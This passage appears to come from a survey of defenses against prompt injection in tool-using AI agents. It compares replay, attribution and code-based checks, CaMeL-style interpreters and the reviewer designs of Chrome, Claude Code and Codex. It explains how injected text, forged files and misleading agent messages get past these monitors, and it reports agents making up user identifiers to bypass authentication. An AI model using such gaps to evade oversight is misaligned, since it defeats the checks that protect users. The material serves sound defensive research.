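Liang and colleagues compared SIEVE with a version that sends every monitored action to the reviewing model. SIEVE sends only the actions that code cannot settle, which reduced these calls from 3.60 to 2.05 per task (43.1%) and time per task by 24.5%, while clean utility stayed at 97.5%. Total tokens, the units of text for which model providers charge, fell by only 11.5%, because the agent's own reasoning and the Intent Graph used about as many tokens in both versions. The comparison used only clean tasks, so it does not show whether SIEVE lets more attacks through than the version that reviews every action.

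### Running the agent a second time

A checker can also change the agent's input and observe whether the action changes. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent is no longer working on the user's task. Its next action depends on the injected text and hardly at all on the request:

P(a | q, H′) ≈ P(a | O′)

Here q is the request, H′ is the record of earlier actions and results, including the injection, and O′ contains only the tool results. For normal work, the first probability should be much larger than the second.

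MELON runs the agent twice at each step, once normally and once with a neutral prompt in place of the user's request. The second run receives all the tool results so far but not the agent's earlier actions. If both runs propose similar tool calls, MELON reports an attack. It stores the second run's calls to compare with later calls from the normal run, because an agent with no user task may carry out the injected task immediately, while the normal run gets to it several steps later. Combining MELON with a defensive prompt reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 0.32% with GPT-4o, at a utility of 68.72%.

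In the bill example, the second run receives the bill but not the user's request to pay it. If it proposes paying the service fee anyway, MELON detects the attack. But a bill is a request for money, so the second run might also propose the real payment, and MELON would then stop the payment the user wanted.

MELON's results on AgentLure suggest that such errors are common. When Weng and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini, only 1.6% of attacks succeeded, but MELON blocked at least one action in 35.0% of clean runs. The agent completed 65.0% of clean tasks with MELON and 92.5% without it. With MELON, it completed only 10.9% of tasks under attack.

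AttriGuard, the defense by He and colleagues, reverses the experiment. It keeps the user's request and weakens the outside text. If a call disappears, the text was probably directing the agent instead of informing it. He and colleagues define the influence of that text on a call c as

CE(c) = log P(c | H) − log P(c | H⁰),

where H is the real history and H⁰ is an ideal version in which outside text still supplies facts but cannot steer the agent. A large value makes the call suspect. Commercial models usually do not reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard reruns the agent once on an approximation of H⁰ and checks whether the call survives.

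A language model makes the approximation by rewriting each tool result. It turns structured data into ordinary sentences and commands into reports. For example, an order to email a file becomes a statement that the document contains an instruction to email it. An optional third step weakens claims that one thing requires another. The rerun keeps the agent's real past actions, because two independent runs could differ for harmless reasons.

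AttriGuard allows a call if the rerun uses the same tool with the same arguments, and blocks it if the rerun does not use the tool at all. If only the arguments differ, a model compares both versions with the user's request.

In the rerun for the bill, the agent should still propose the real payment, because the user asked for it. The injected line is now a neutral statement that a fee is payable to another account, so the agent might drop the fee, but it might also treat it as part of the bill. Even if it drops the fee, the payment tool still appears in the rerun, so the decision is left to the model that compares arguments.

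He et al. tested AttriGuard on 882 of AgentDojo's 944 attack cases. They excluded the other 62 because the attack produced only text, or because the user had let outside content fully determine the attacker's action or an essential argument. None of the tested attacks succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Flash or Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. When no attack was present, the share of tasks completed rose from 57.61% to 67.39% with Gemini but fell from 59.78% to 54.35% with Llama.

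With GPT-4.1-mini and the most detailed injection wording, rewriting only the structured data left attack success at 12.17%. Also rewriting the commands reduced it to zero, but clean utility fell from 76.47% to 70.59%. Clean utility fell further, to 61.76%, when the agent worked directly from the rewritten text, which supports using that text only for the check.

Replay measures the influence of outside text on an action, but the user may want that influence. Someone who asks an agent to carry out the requests in a colleague's email expects the email to determine what the agent does. Causal signals can therefore make legitimate tool use look like an attack. The 2026 paper *Influence Is Not Authority* addresses this problem.

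### Tracing the action back to the text behind it

Replay can show that outside text drove an action, but not which sentence was responsible. ActGuard, by Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), looks for that sentence and removes it. Each time the agent proposes an action, the agent also predicts one to three tools it might use next. If it then proposes using a tool it didn't predict, ActGuard checks the action more closely instead of blocking it.

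ActGuard divides earlier tool results into passages of 80 to 180 characters and retrieves the five most relevant to the proposed action. If the tool is unexpected, ActGuard hides each passage s in turn and measures the effect:

Δ(s) = (1/|f|) log [P(f | H) / P(f | H∖s)] − (1/|f*|) log [P(f* | H) / P(f* | H∖s)]

Here f is the proposed tool, f* is the most likely of the predicted tools, and H∖s is the history without the passage. P also depends on the user's request. Dividing by |f| and |f*|, the lengths of the tool names in tokens, keeps long names from distorting the comparison. A positive score means that the passage favored the proposed tool over the predicted one. The probabilities come from a separate model, Llama 3.1 8B, so they only approximate what influenced the agent.

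If the tool was predicted, ActGuard searches for the source of the arguments instead. A payment tool is expected for the bill, so ActGuard would search for the fee's account number, which should lead directly to the injected line.

A reviewing model then examines the retrieved passages and their neighbors. If it finds an injection, ActGuard hides only the passages that contain it, and the agent proposes a new action, which goes through the same check. In the reviewing model's instructions, text that says where to send the money for the bill is an example of harmless content, and text that demands a transfer before the agent answers is an example of an attack. A modest service fee falls between these examples. Extra work that the user's request does not need also counts as an attack under the instructions, so the model should flag the fee unless it accepts it as part of the bill.

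Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on AgentDyn, a benchmark with longer tasks and legitimate third-party instructions. It has 60 clean tasks and 560 attack cases. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent and GPT-5-mini as the reviewer, ActGuard reduced the attack success rate from 51.07% to 2.14%. The agent completed 48.33% of the clean tasks, compared with 46.67% undefended. With the DRIFT defense, 3.57% of the attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 18.33% of the clean tasks. With the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, no attack succeeded against ActGuard, but the share of clean tasks completed fell from 70.00% to 60.00%.

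Tracing the arguments prevents many attacks. Without it, attack success in the daily-life part of AgentDyn rose from 3.0% to 24.5%. The choice of reviewer mainly affects utility. When GPT-4o-mini reviewed the passages, about three in ten of those it identified as injections were harmless, and utility under attack was 23.96%, half of what it was with GPT-5-mini.

ARGUS, the defense Weng and colleagues published with AgentLure, leaves suspicious text where it is but does not let it justify an action. It keeps a graph that links each piece of text to the actions it influenced, and each action to the text it returned. Four components, all built on language models, use this graph:

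1. The first divides each new text into spans and labels them benign or anomalous. A span is anomalous if it conflicts with the task or makes a claim that nothing earlier in the graph supports.
2. When the agent proposes a state-changing action, the second traces each argument back to the spans that support it.
3. If any argument rests on an anomalous span, the third asks whether the benign spans alone would justify the same value.
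4. The fourth checks the whole action against three statements about the task that ARGUS derived from the user's request at the start.

In Weng and colleagues' example, the injected text in the bill cites a compliance policy. The agent never looked up such a policy, so ARGUS labels the claim anomalous. The fee depends on that claim and the benign spans do not support it, so ARGUS blocks the payment and tells the agent to verify the payee. The real payment can go ahead because its account number comes from a benign span. An early version of ARGUS deleted all anomalous spans, which lowered utility because many are harmless unless an action depends on them.

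With GPT-4o-mini on AgentLure, ARGUS reduced attack success from 28.8% to 3.8% and clean utility from 92.5% to 87.5%. Most of the drop in attack success depended on the labeling step, since attack success was 25.0% without it. That step would have less to check if a fee cited no policy.

These methods all struggle when the source is false. If an attacker replaces the entire bill, the attacker's account is the only one listed, and every argument has consistent support. Weng and colleagues say that ARGUS cannot detect such a forgery and propose signed records and checks on who issued the bill. He and colleagues say that tracing causes cannot establish whether content is authentic. Liang and colleagues attribute SIEVE's remaining failures to replaced task content.

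### What the checks cost

Weng and colleagues measured costs on AgentLure with GPT-4o-mini. The table also includes Tool-Filter, one of the defenses that Lin and colleagues compared with VIGIL.

| Defense | Attack success | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Clean runs with a block | Tokens relative to no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% | – | 1.00 |
| Tool-Filter | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% | 25.0% | 0.81 |
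| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% | 35.0% | 1.27 |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% | 7.5% | 2.88 |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% | 7.5% | 1.24 |

Liang and colleagues used the same benchmark with DeepSeek V4 Pro. They measured tokens and model calls on the clean tasks.

| Defense | Attack success | Clean utility | Utility under attack | Tokens per task | Model calls per task | Tokens per completed task |
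|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 100.0% | 47.5% | – | – | – |
| IPIGuard | 2.81% | 42.5% | 27.2% | 21,209 | 6.15 | 49,903 |
| DRIFT | 6.56% | 82.5% | 40.9% | 29,945 | 32.53 | 36,297 |
| ARGUS | 9.69% | 90.0% | 39.1% | 21,545 | 12.15 | 23,939 |
| SIEVE | 5.94% | 97.5% | 43.8% | 17,837 | 7.08 | 18,294 |

In each table, the defense designed by the team that ran the test has the best balance of low attack success and high clean utility. ARGUS lets through 12 of the 320 attacks in its designers' test and 31 in the other. The two tests used different models, so this difference does not show that either team made a mistake, but it is a reason not to compare figures across the tables. In the second table, SIEVE stops only two more attacks than DRIFT, but it completes six more of the 40 clean tasks with far fewer model calls.

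No defense in either table raises utility under attack above the undefended agent's, but this depends on the model and the benchmark. Liang and colleagues found that SIEVE raised utility under attack from 34.1% to 39.4% with Kimi K2.6 on AgentLure, and from 81.67% to 86.43% with DeepSeek-V3.1 on AgentDojo. Weng and colleagues found that ARGUS raised it from 42.8% to 46.4% on AgentDojo.

A defense may use few tokens only because it leaves work unfinished. Tool-Filter uses fewer tokens than an agent with no defense but completes only 65.0% of the clean tasks. IPIGuard uses about as many tokens per task as ARGUS but twice as many per completed task.

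Defenses also add waiting time. In AgentDojo runs under attack with Gemini 2.5 Flash, He and colleagues measured an average of 11 seconds without a defense, 17 with MELON, 32 with AttriGuard and 103 with IPIGuard. On AgentDyn, Wang and colleagues measured 54 seconds per task without a defense, 106 with ActGuard and 237 with DRIFT. ActGuard used about a quarter more tokens than the undefended agent, with output tokens weighted for their higher price.

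Long tasks give a checker more chances to block a legitimate action. AttriGuard tests every call with a separate rerun, and some of AgentDojo's travel tasks need up to 18 calls. Llama 3.3 70B lost roughly 20 percentage points of clean utility on the travel tasks, which He and colleagues attribute to the model's tendency to vary its calls between runs. They suggest asking the user to confirm a flagged call instead of blocking it.

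## What can ordinary code verify in advance?

Nearly all the methods for recognizing a hijacked action use a language model for the hard cases. Ordinary code takes less compute, returns the same verdict every time, and does not follow instructions planted in a document. SIEVE already uses it to settle easy cases. Code can settle many more if the action is in a form it can check, or if someone has written down what the agent may do.

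### Admit, refuse or abstain

A read-only check by code either admits an action, refuses it or abstains. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested such checks on shell commands and file edits, two common actions of coding agents.

Althoubi fixes the intended effect of each test action in advance and compares it with the actual effect. The action succeeds if the two match. In what Althoubi calls a clean failure, the checker or the tool refuses the action, and the agent receives an error and can try again. In a silent failure, the action has a different effect from the intended one, and no error appears. Silent failures are more dangerous because the agent carries on as if the action had worked.

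For a shell command, the verifier checks whether the line parses, whether the program exists, and whether the program accepts each option. It uses the shell's own tools for the first two checks. For the third, it compiles a list of options from the program's help text and manual. If it finds none, it abstains and lets the command through.

Althoubi ran the verifier on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. One fifth were valid examples from a public collection. Each of the others had one error, split equally among four types: a nonexistent program, broken syntax, an invalid long option or an invalid short option.

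| Tests applied | Invalid commands caught | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Program exists, line parses | 50.0% | 0% |
| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, abstaining on ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

All 198 false blocks involved valid options that the verifier had failed to extract from the help text. About 30% of these options had a single dash followed by several letters, a form that can mean one option or several run together. When the verifier abstained on that form, the false-block rate fell to 7.0%. The share of errors caught did not fall, but it could not have, because the benchmark contains no invalid options of that form.

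The perfect results for syntax and missing programs also follow from how Althoubi built the test. The benchmark labels a line as broken if the shell's parser rejects it, and the verifier applies the same parser. This definition is reasonable, but the results don't measure how often agents write broken lines. Althoubi tried 42 commands from one of Anthropic's Claude models, and all were valid.

In deployment, Althoubi suggests blocking a command only if it fails one of the first two tests, and issuing a warning about suspicious options. Even the first two tests can be wrong on a real machine, because a command may be a user's own shortcut instead of an installed program. Once the list of options exists, the check typically takes 2.55 milliseconds, which is fast enough for an agent to run it on every command.

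A command that deletes the wrong folder can pass all three tests. Althoubi limits the method to honest mistakes and to whether an action can run as written. Other checks are needed to determine whether anyone wants the action.

### Why the form of an action matters

Suppose an agent reads a file and proposes to insert code after line 12. If another program has since added a line at the top, the code will go in the wrong place, and a checker can't detect this from the line number alone. If the agent instead quotes the code next to the insertion point, the checker can search the file for it and reject the edit if the quoted text is missing or appears more than once.

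Althoubi compared ways of expressing an edit, using 640 edits to 224 Python files. In some trials, before the edit arrived, the file's indentation had changed or lines above the target had been added or removed.

| How the edit identifies its target | Success, unchanged file | Success, changed file | Silent failure, changed file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted code, exact match | 100% | 17.6% | 0% |
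| Quoted code, ignoring spacing | 100% | 57.1% | 0% |
| Quoted code, approximate match | 100% | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Standard "diff" with surrounding lines | 100% | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

Naming the function to replace is also risky. Edits made this way targeted the wrong function in 12.7% of cases even when the file had not changed, because two functions can share a name.

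Quoting the target lets a program check it, but the program still has to do the check. When Althoubi made the program accept the first match it found, exact quotation produced silent failures in 2.0% of cases. When one edit changed several places, each quotation was shorter, and silent failures with approximate matching rose to 39.3%.

Althoubi's own tool, Robust-Apply, rejects very short quotations and accepts a unique match that is exact or differs only in spacing. Otherwise, it accepts the closest match only if its similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds the runner-up's by at least 0.20. It produced one silent failure in 8,320 trials. The tradeoff is that it completed only 51% of single-place edits to changed files, compared with 98% for approximate matching.

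When a check is inconclusive, Robust-Apply rejects the edit, but the command verifier allows the command. This makes sense because a program usually returns an error when given an invalid option, whereas a misplaced edit can go unnoticed. Any system whose checker can abstain needs a default for those cases, and the right default depends on whether it is easier to recover from wrongly blocking an action or wrongly allowing one.

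Payments could be checked in a similar way to quoted edits. A call that contains only an account number and an amount gives code little to compare. If a call to pay an electricity bill also had to name the payee and the customer number, code could look up the company's account in the user's records and refuse a service fee payable to a different account. This requires trustworthy records, and any such check can go out of date if the state changes before the action runs.

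### Rules that cover a whole task

Some limits depend on what the agent has already done. Consider a rule that a patient may receive at most D milligrams of a drug in 24 hours. A new dose d at time t is permitted only if

d + (sum of doses given in the 24 hours before t) ≤ D.

Code can read the time and amount of each dose from a log and total the amounts, whereas a language model has to find every dose in a long history, work out which ones count, and add them up correctly.

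In Nguyen's *VerAct*, a language model proposes each action, and symbolic rules decide whether it may go ahead. The rules enforce constraints such as medication limits, financial thresholds and operational prerequisites. Over 28,080 episodes with four models, VerAct achieved 80.1% success without violating a constraint, compared with 15.4% for guardrails based on code generation.

When language models verified their own actions instead, performance fell by 41%. Nguyen attributes 62.9% of the problem to confusion about time and 33.5% to arithmetic errors. This is good evidence for having code check sums and sequences. It is weaker evidence of how a separate model would do on a question that has no formula, such as whether a service fee is genuine.

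A small pilot also supports using code for checks. In *VReAct* (2026), a small model answered multi-step questions, and code checks made eight of the nine observed corrections at no additional cost.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, apply rules to the agent's plan as well as to its individual actions. One of their rules concerns airline bookings: before canceling a reservation, the agent must confirm that the passenger has not already flown part of it. In simplified notation, the rule is

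∀c ∈ Cancel, ∃c′ ∈ CheckNotFlown: c′ ≺ c ∧ id(c′) = id(c) ∧ result(c′) = true.

For every cancellation c, there must be an earlier check c′ on the same reservation, and its result must be "true".

The planner, a language model, writes a plan as a set of steps with conditions for moving between them. Before the agent calls any tool, a program verifier called Dafny tries to prove that the plan cannot get stuck, that every path through it obeys the rules, and that each call meets its tool's requirements. For a call at step s, the last of these means proving

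Σ(s) ∧ g ⇒ P,

where Σ(s) is everything known on reaching the step, g is the condition for taking that branch, and P is what the tool requires. In one example, the planner writes a plan that looks up a reservation, checks that the customer booked it within the last 24 hours, and cancels it. Dafny rejects the plan because it never checks whether the passenger has flown. The planner receives an explanation and can try again, up to eight times.

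A monitor also checks every call against the rules just before the call runs, because the agent may depart from the plan and Dafny may fail to prove that the plan follows some of the rules. If the monitor blocks a call, the agent can still use the plan to see what else it could do.

When He, Desai and colleagues ran 207 tasks with four models, they recorded no violations. The table shows their results with Claude Opus 4.6. Airline and Retail simulate customer service, and Toolathlon consists of long tasks with files and documents.

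| Benchmark | Tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | Completed with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 50 | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 114 | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 43 | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

Soteria's gains in customer service are large. On Toolathlon, it completes more tasks without a violation but fewer tasks overall, and its success rate ranges from 9.3% to 18.6% across the four models. It also costs more when a customer keeps adding requests, because each turn needs a new plan. An airline task with Opus cost $0.80 on average, compared with $0.32 without a guardrail.

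The absence of violations is due to the monitor. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, verified plans alone left 12 violations, and adding the monitor removed them all. But while a monitor can stop a forbidden call, it cannot make the agent take a required step later. For example, one Toolathlon rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it. Dafny can enforce this rule by rejecting a plan that omits the step.

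Agents also need help recovering after a check blocks an action. In *The Verifier Tax* (2026), runtime checks intercepted up to 94% of actions that broke the rules, yet agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks safely in most settings. The proportion of blocked runs that recovered ranged from 21% in simpler tasks to almost none in complex retail tasks.

### CaMeL and the source of each value

Fixed rules about payments can also depend on where data came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, which does this with an interpreter, a program that runs other programs one instruction at a time. CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide an agent between a privileged language model, which receives the user's request but no outside text, and a quarantined one, which reads the outside text but cannot call tools.

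The privileged model writes the plan as a short Python program. For the bill with two payees, the program might look like this:

```
bill = read_file("bill.txt")
details = quarantined_model("Find the payee's account and the amount due.", bill)
send_money(details.account, details.amount)
```

The interpreter runs the program and records the sources of each value. Before a tool call, it checks this record against security policies. One policy might prohibit emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

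The injected line cannot add a second payment because the program contains only one. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). Outside data can determine which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new branch. Outside data can still corrupt a value, such as by getting the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number. A policy against paying accounts found in files would block payment to the attacker, but it would also block the real payment.

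*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that two injections succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation on AgentDojo. In one, the user had asked the agent to make a payment by following instructions in a document that the attacker controlled. CaMeL's designers considered this outside the threats they meant to address. The other was a quirk of the grading, which counted the attack as successful because the agent quoted a hotel review word for word.

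Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL, with and without its policies, on AgentDojo's banking tasks and compared it with their own agent, Randori. The attack column includes only completed runs.

| System | Model | Policies | Clean utility | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | Off | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL | MiMo-v2.5 | Off | 70.8% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL | GPT-5.2 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
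| CaMeL | MiMo-v2.5 | On | 37.5% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | On | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | On | 64.6% | 0 of 432 |

Turning on CaMeL's policies clearly reduces utility by a large amount, even though the utility figures come from only 16 user tasks and are uncertain by about 20 percentage points or more either way. The policies' security benefit looks small because separating the two models already stops almost every attack. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairs, the attacker needs an action that the program for the user's task would normally never include.

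The policies matter more when attackers corrupt data instead of planting instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), such attacks succeeded 23.1% of the time against CaMeL with its normal policies. None succeeded against its strict mode, which also tracks the influence data has when it determines which branch of the code runs.

Randori regains much of the lost utility by letting the plan endorse a value, which means marking it as trusted even though it comes from an untrusted source. The model writes these endorsements before the agent reads any outside text. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, the plan can endorse the account number on the bill. Both successful attacks on Randori exploited endorsement by replacing the whole file with a malicious payment request. Without endorsement, that attack fails, but clean utility with Qwen3.7-plus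 falls from 75.0% to 62.5%.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's tracking. For instance, inserting an untrusted value into text can make the interpreter treat the value as trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) had already warned that strong guarantees about information flow are difficult in Python, and recommended a simpler language designed for security. Randori's plans run in such a language, and Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to prove that its interpreter tracks information correctly.

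Committing to a program in advance still lowers agents' success rates, although less for stronger models. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks that several agents perform together. CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures came from committing to the program before the agents had obtained their data.

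The same team found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent delegates to another. The first agent may put outside text into its request, and the second then treats the whole request as coming from a trusted user. Across 949 attacked cases and five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent. Sending instructions and data through separate channels reduced the rate to zero.

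Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder still, because the program has to anticipate what might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) found that these programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 on AgentDojo. They report keeping up to 57% of frontier models' performance with five attempts at each task, but 28.4% with one. An attacker can also display false information that makes the agent take the wrong branch, such as a fake cookie notice that sends it to another website. Two kinds of cross-check did not reliably stop these attacks.

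### What the rules leave out

Someone has to turn a company's policies into rules that code can apply. For Soteria, a language model wrote the first draft, and the researchers then went through the policies clause by clause. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced sets of 24, 33 and 41 formulas. Even so, when they audited their results, they found that some rules were missing and that they had encoded others incorrectly.

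Soteria's monitor blocks any call that would break one of these formulas, and the researchers use the same formulas to count violations. A count of zero therefore confirms that the monitor works, but it doesn't rule out harm that the formulas omit. The clause-by-clause check covered rules that govern state-changing actions and that code can enforce from the record of tool calls. An agent that cancels a booking correctly but misinforms the customer about the refund may break none of these rules. VerAct's result of zero likewise applies only to the constraints in its rules.

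An agent can also satisfy a rule without serving its purpose. In *The Verifier Tax*, models got past mandatory authentication by making up user identifiers. A stricter rule could require the identifier to come from the customer's message, much as one of Soteria's rules requires a refund amount to come from a reservation record. But someone has to foresee that models might make up identifiers before writing that rule.

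A rule that allows payments only to accounts the user has paid before would block the service fee in the bill with two payees, but it would also block the first payment to a new electricity company. Garby and colleagues cite another team's finding that many AgentDojo tasks "involve flows that no secure policy would admit". That team suggests asking the user to confirm such actions.

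## What should a reviewing model see?

When fixed rules cannot settle a case, many products pass the decision to a reviewing model, whose verdict depends on what it reads. In the example of the bill with two payees, a reviewer that sees only the user's request and the two proposed payments cannot tell which account belongs to the electricity company. A reviewer that also reads the bill might be able to tell, but it would also read the attacker's explanation for the service fee. The agent's own messages pose the same problem, because the agent may use them to explain why a strange-looking command is harmless or may repeat a false claim from a web page.

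Four products differ in what they show the reviewing model. Chrome, Google's browser, has an agent that clicks and types on websites. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents. Google's semantic governance policies are a service for companies that run their own agents.

| Reviewer | What it receives | What it does not receive | What it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome's User Alignment Critic | The user's goal, metadata about the proposed action | Unfiltered web content | Each action the agent proposes |
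| Claude Code's auto mode | User messages, tool calls | The agent's prose, tool results | Actions that fixed rules have not settled |
| Codex Auto-review | User messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls and results | The agent's hidden reasoning | Requests to leave the sandbox |
| Google's semantic governance policies | The user's prompt, chat history, list of tools, company rules | Records outside the conversation | Each tool call the model proposes |

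### Keeping the reviewer away from the page

Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes the most isolated of these reviewers. A planning model reads the web page and proposes the next step, such as adding a T-shirt to a shopping cart. Parker accepts that hostile web content can mislead this model. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the step serves the user's goal and vetoes it if it doesn't. The Critic sees metadata about the step but no unfiltered web content.

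Google based the design partly on CaMeL and on the split between a privileged and a quarantined model. Unlike CaMeL's planner, Chrome's chooses each step after reading the page, so it can adapt to what it finds, and only the check is isolated from the page's content.

According to Parker, this means that the web cannot poison the Critic "directly". An attacker may still be able to influence it indirectly, because the planner writes the action after reading the page, and the metadata could include something the attacker chose, such as a product name or a web address. How much of this reaches the Critic depends on which details the metadata contains, and Parker does not list them.

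Isolation also leaves the Critic with little information for judging an action. In the bill example, it would know that the user wants to pay for electricity and that the planner proposes a payment, but this is true of both payments.

Chrome has other controls for such cases. One limits the websites involved in a task. A gating function, which does not read web content either, decides which origins are relevant (an origin is roughly one website). The design sorts them into two sets:

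- **Read-only origins**, from which the agent may take in content.
- **Read-writable origins**, where it may also click and type.

The planner never receives parts of a page that come from any other origin, as embedded advertisements usually do. Data from the permitted sites can go only to the read-writable ones. When the planner tries to open a new site, a variant of the Critic judges whether the site is relevant. Because a web address can carry stolen data, code also restricts model-generated addresses to known, public ones. As of December 2025, Chrome tracked only the read-writable set and had not yet added the separate limit on reading.

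Origin sets would not stop the service fee, because both payments go through the same bank's website. But Chrome also asks the user to confirm before it opens a banking site or signs in with a saved password, and it tries to pause before any purchase, payment or message. So the user has to notice the wrong account number before approving the payment.

The design had not changed much by August 2026. Berschadski (2026) writes in *Future Mode Part 2* that the Critic analyzes only metadata and that Chrome requires human approval for high-stakes actions such as financial transactions, so in practice the Critic mostly filters the many small steps leading up to such an action.

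### Showing commands but not explanations

Claude Code's auto mode, which Anthropic introduced in March 2026, gives its reviewer the full text of each command. Most actions never reach this reviewer, because Claude Code sorts them into three tiers:

1. It allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file search, and actions that match a narrow rule the user has set, such as permission to run a code formatter.
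2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can inspect them through version control.
3. It sends everything else to a classifier, including shell commands, web fetches, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere.

Users can also write rules that forbid an action or require a permission prompt. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, these rules run before the classifier, so a mistaken verdict cannot override them.

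The classifier is a language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch) that receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's prose, the descriptions attached to its calls, and all tool results. According to the unofficial guide claudefa.st, the classifier also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that a project can contain. In a project with many outside contributors, one of them might be able to influence the verdict through that file.

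Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved an action. It removes tool results because hostile text usually arrives in them. Suppose a file contains an instruction to upload the project's secret keys to a web address for "validation", and the agent tries to comply. The classifier never sees the file, but it sees an upload of secrets that the user did not request, which is enough to justify blocking it.

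Some commands hide what they do, so the classifier's instructions tell it to judge the real effect. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier evaluates the script's contents, which it can read in the earlier tool call. It treats a chain of commands as a single action. It then works through three questions:

- Does the action match a block rule? There are more than twenty by default, against actions such as destroying data, leaking it, weakening security and skipping safety checks.
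- Does an exception apply? One exception covers installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.
- Did the user authorize this action? Anything the agent chose for itself counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise.

By default, the classifier trusts only the code repository the agent is working in. Users can add other places, such as their company's storage, so that the classifier stops blocking routine transfers.

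To save time, the classifier works in two stages. In the first, it answers in a single token whether to block the action, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is to block, it reads the same input again and reasons in writing before deciding. The second stage lowered the false-block rate on Anthropic's own traffic from 8.5% to 0.4%, but let a few more dangerous actions through. Only the final instruction differs between the stages, so the second can reuse most of the first one's computation.

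The main drawback of hiding query results from the classifier is that it cannot tell where the agent got its information. Suppose the agent proposes to cancel "job abc123" on a shared computing cluster, and the user never mentioned that ID. The agent may have found it with a query or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for protection against injections. In one incident from its log, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Auto mode blocks that call, but a call to delete the right job would look much the same to the classifier.

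The bill raises the same difficulty. The classifier might flag the agent's two proposed payments as suspicious because the user mentioned one bill, but its input doesn't show which account is genuine.

Ordinary code could recover some of the lost information. The software around the agent could report that "abc123" appeared in a particular query result without showing the classifier the result. This would distinguish values the agent looked up from values it invented, much as SIEVE's bindings do, but it would not show that the agent picked the right job.

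Claude Code hides tool results from the classifier, but the agent still reads them. A separate probe therefore scans each result first and adds a warning to the agent's context if it finds a likely injection. An attacker has to get past the probe, hijack the agent, and then produce an action that looks authorized to a classifier that never saw the injected text.

Use of auto mode has grown since its launch. When it became the default for individual and team plans in August 2026, enterprise customers still had to turn it on themselves (Vonk, 2026, *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*). According to Anthropic's current documentation, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283 onward, unless a setting changes this.

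### Letting the reviewer examine the evidence

OpenAI gives its reviewer much more to read. Codex works in a sandbox that by default lets it read files, edit one chosen folder and run local commands, but not use the network. It has to request permission for anything else. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a mode in which a second Codex agent answers these requests in place of the user. OpenAI separates the two roles because training pushes the main agent to complete its task, so it may treat a boundary as an obstacle to get around, while the reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run.

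According to the product's documentation, OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives a compact transcript and the exact request. The transcript includes the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls with their results. The reviewer can also run read-only checks to find missing information, though it rarely does.

This reviewer could decide the case of job abc123 by reading the query result or looking up the job's owner. For the bill, it could read the document and search the user's files for earlier payments to the electricity company. But it would also read the attacker's line, and possibly an explanation from an agent already misled by it. Read-only access does not protect against this, because a mistaken approval still releases the payment. In OpenAI's tests, people and automated attackers found ways to mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

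It is practical for a reviewer to read a long transcript if it has few actions to judge. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7.

The sandbox's boundary is therefore very important, because an agent that deletes unsaved work in a folder it may edit does not trigger a review. Users also weaken the boundary with standing exceptions. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which can start almost any program. One had permanently allowed a command that launches another Codex agent without restrictions. Claude Code suspends many such rules in auto mode, while OpenAI's documentation advises users to write narrower ones.

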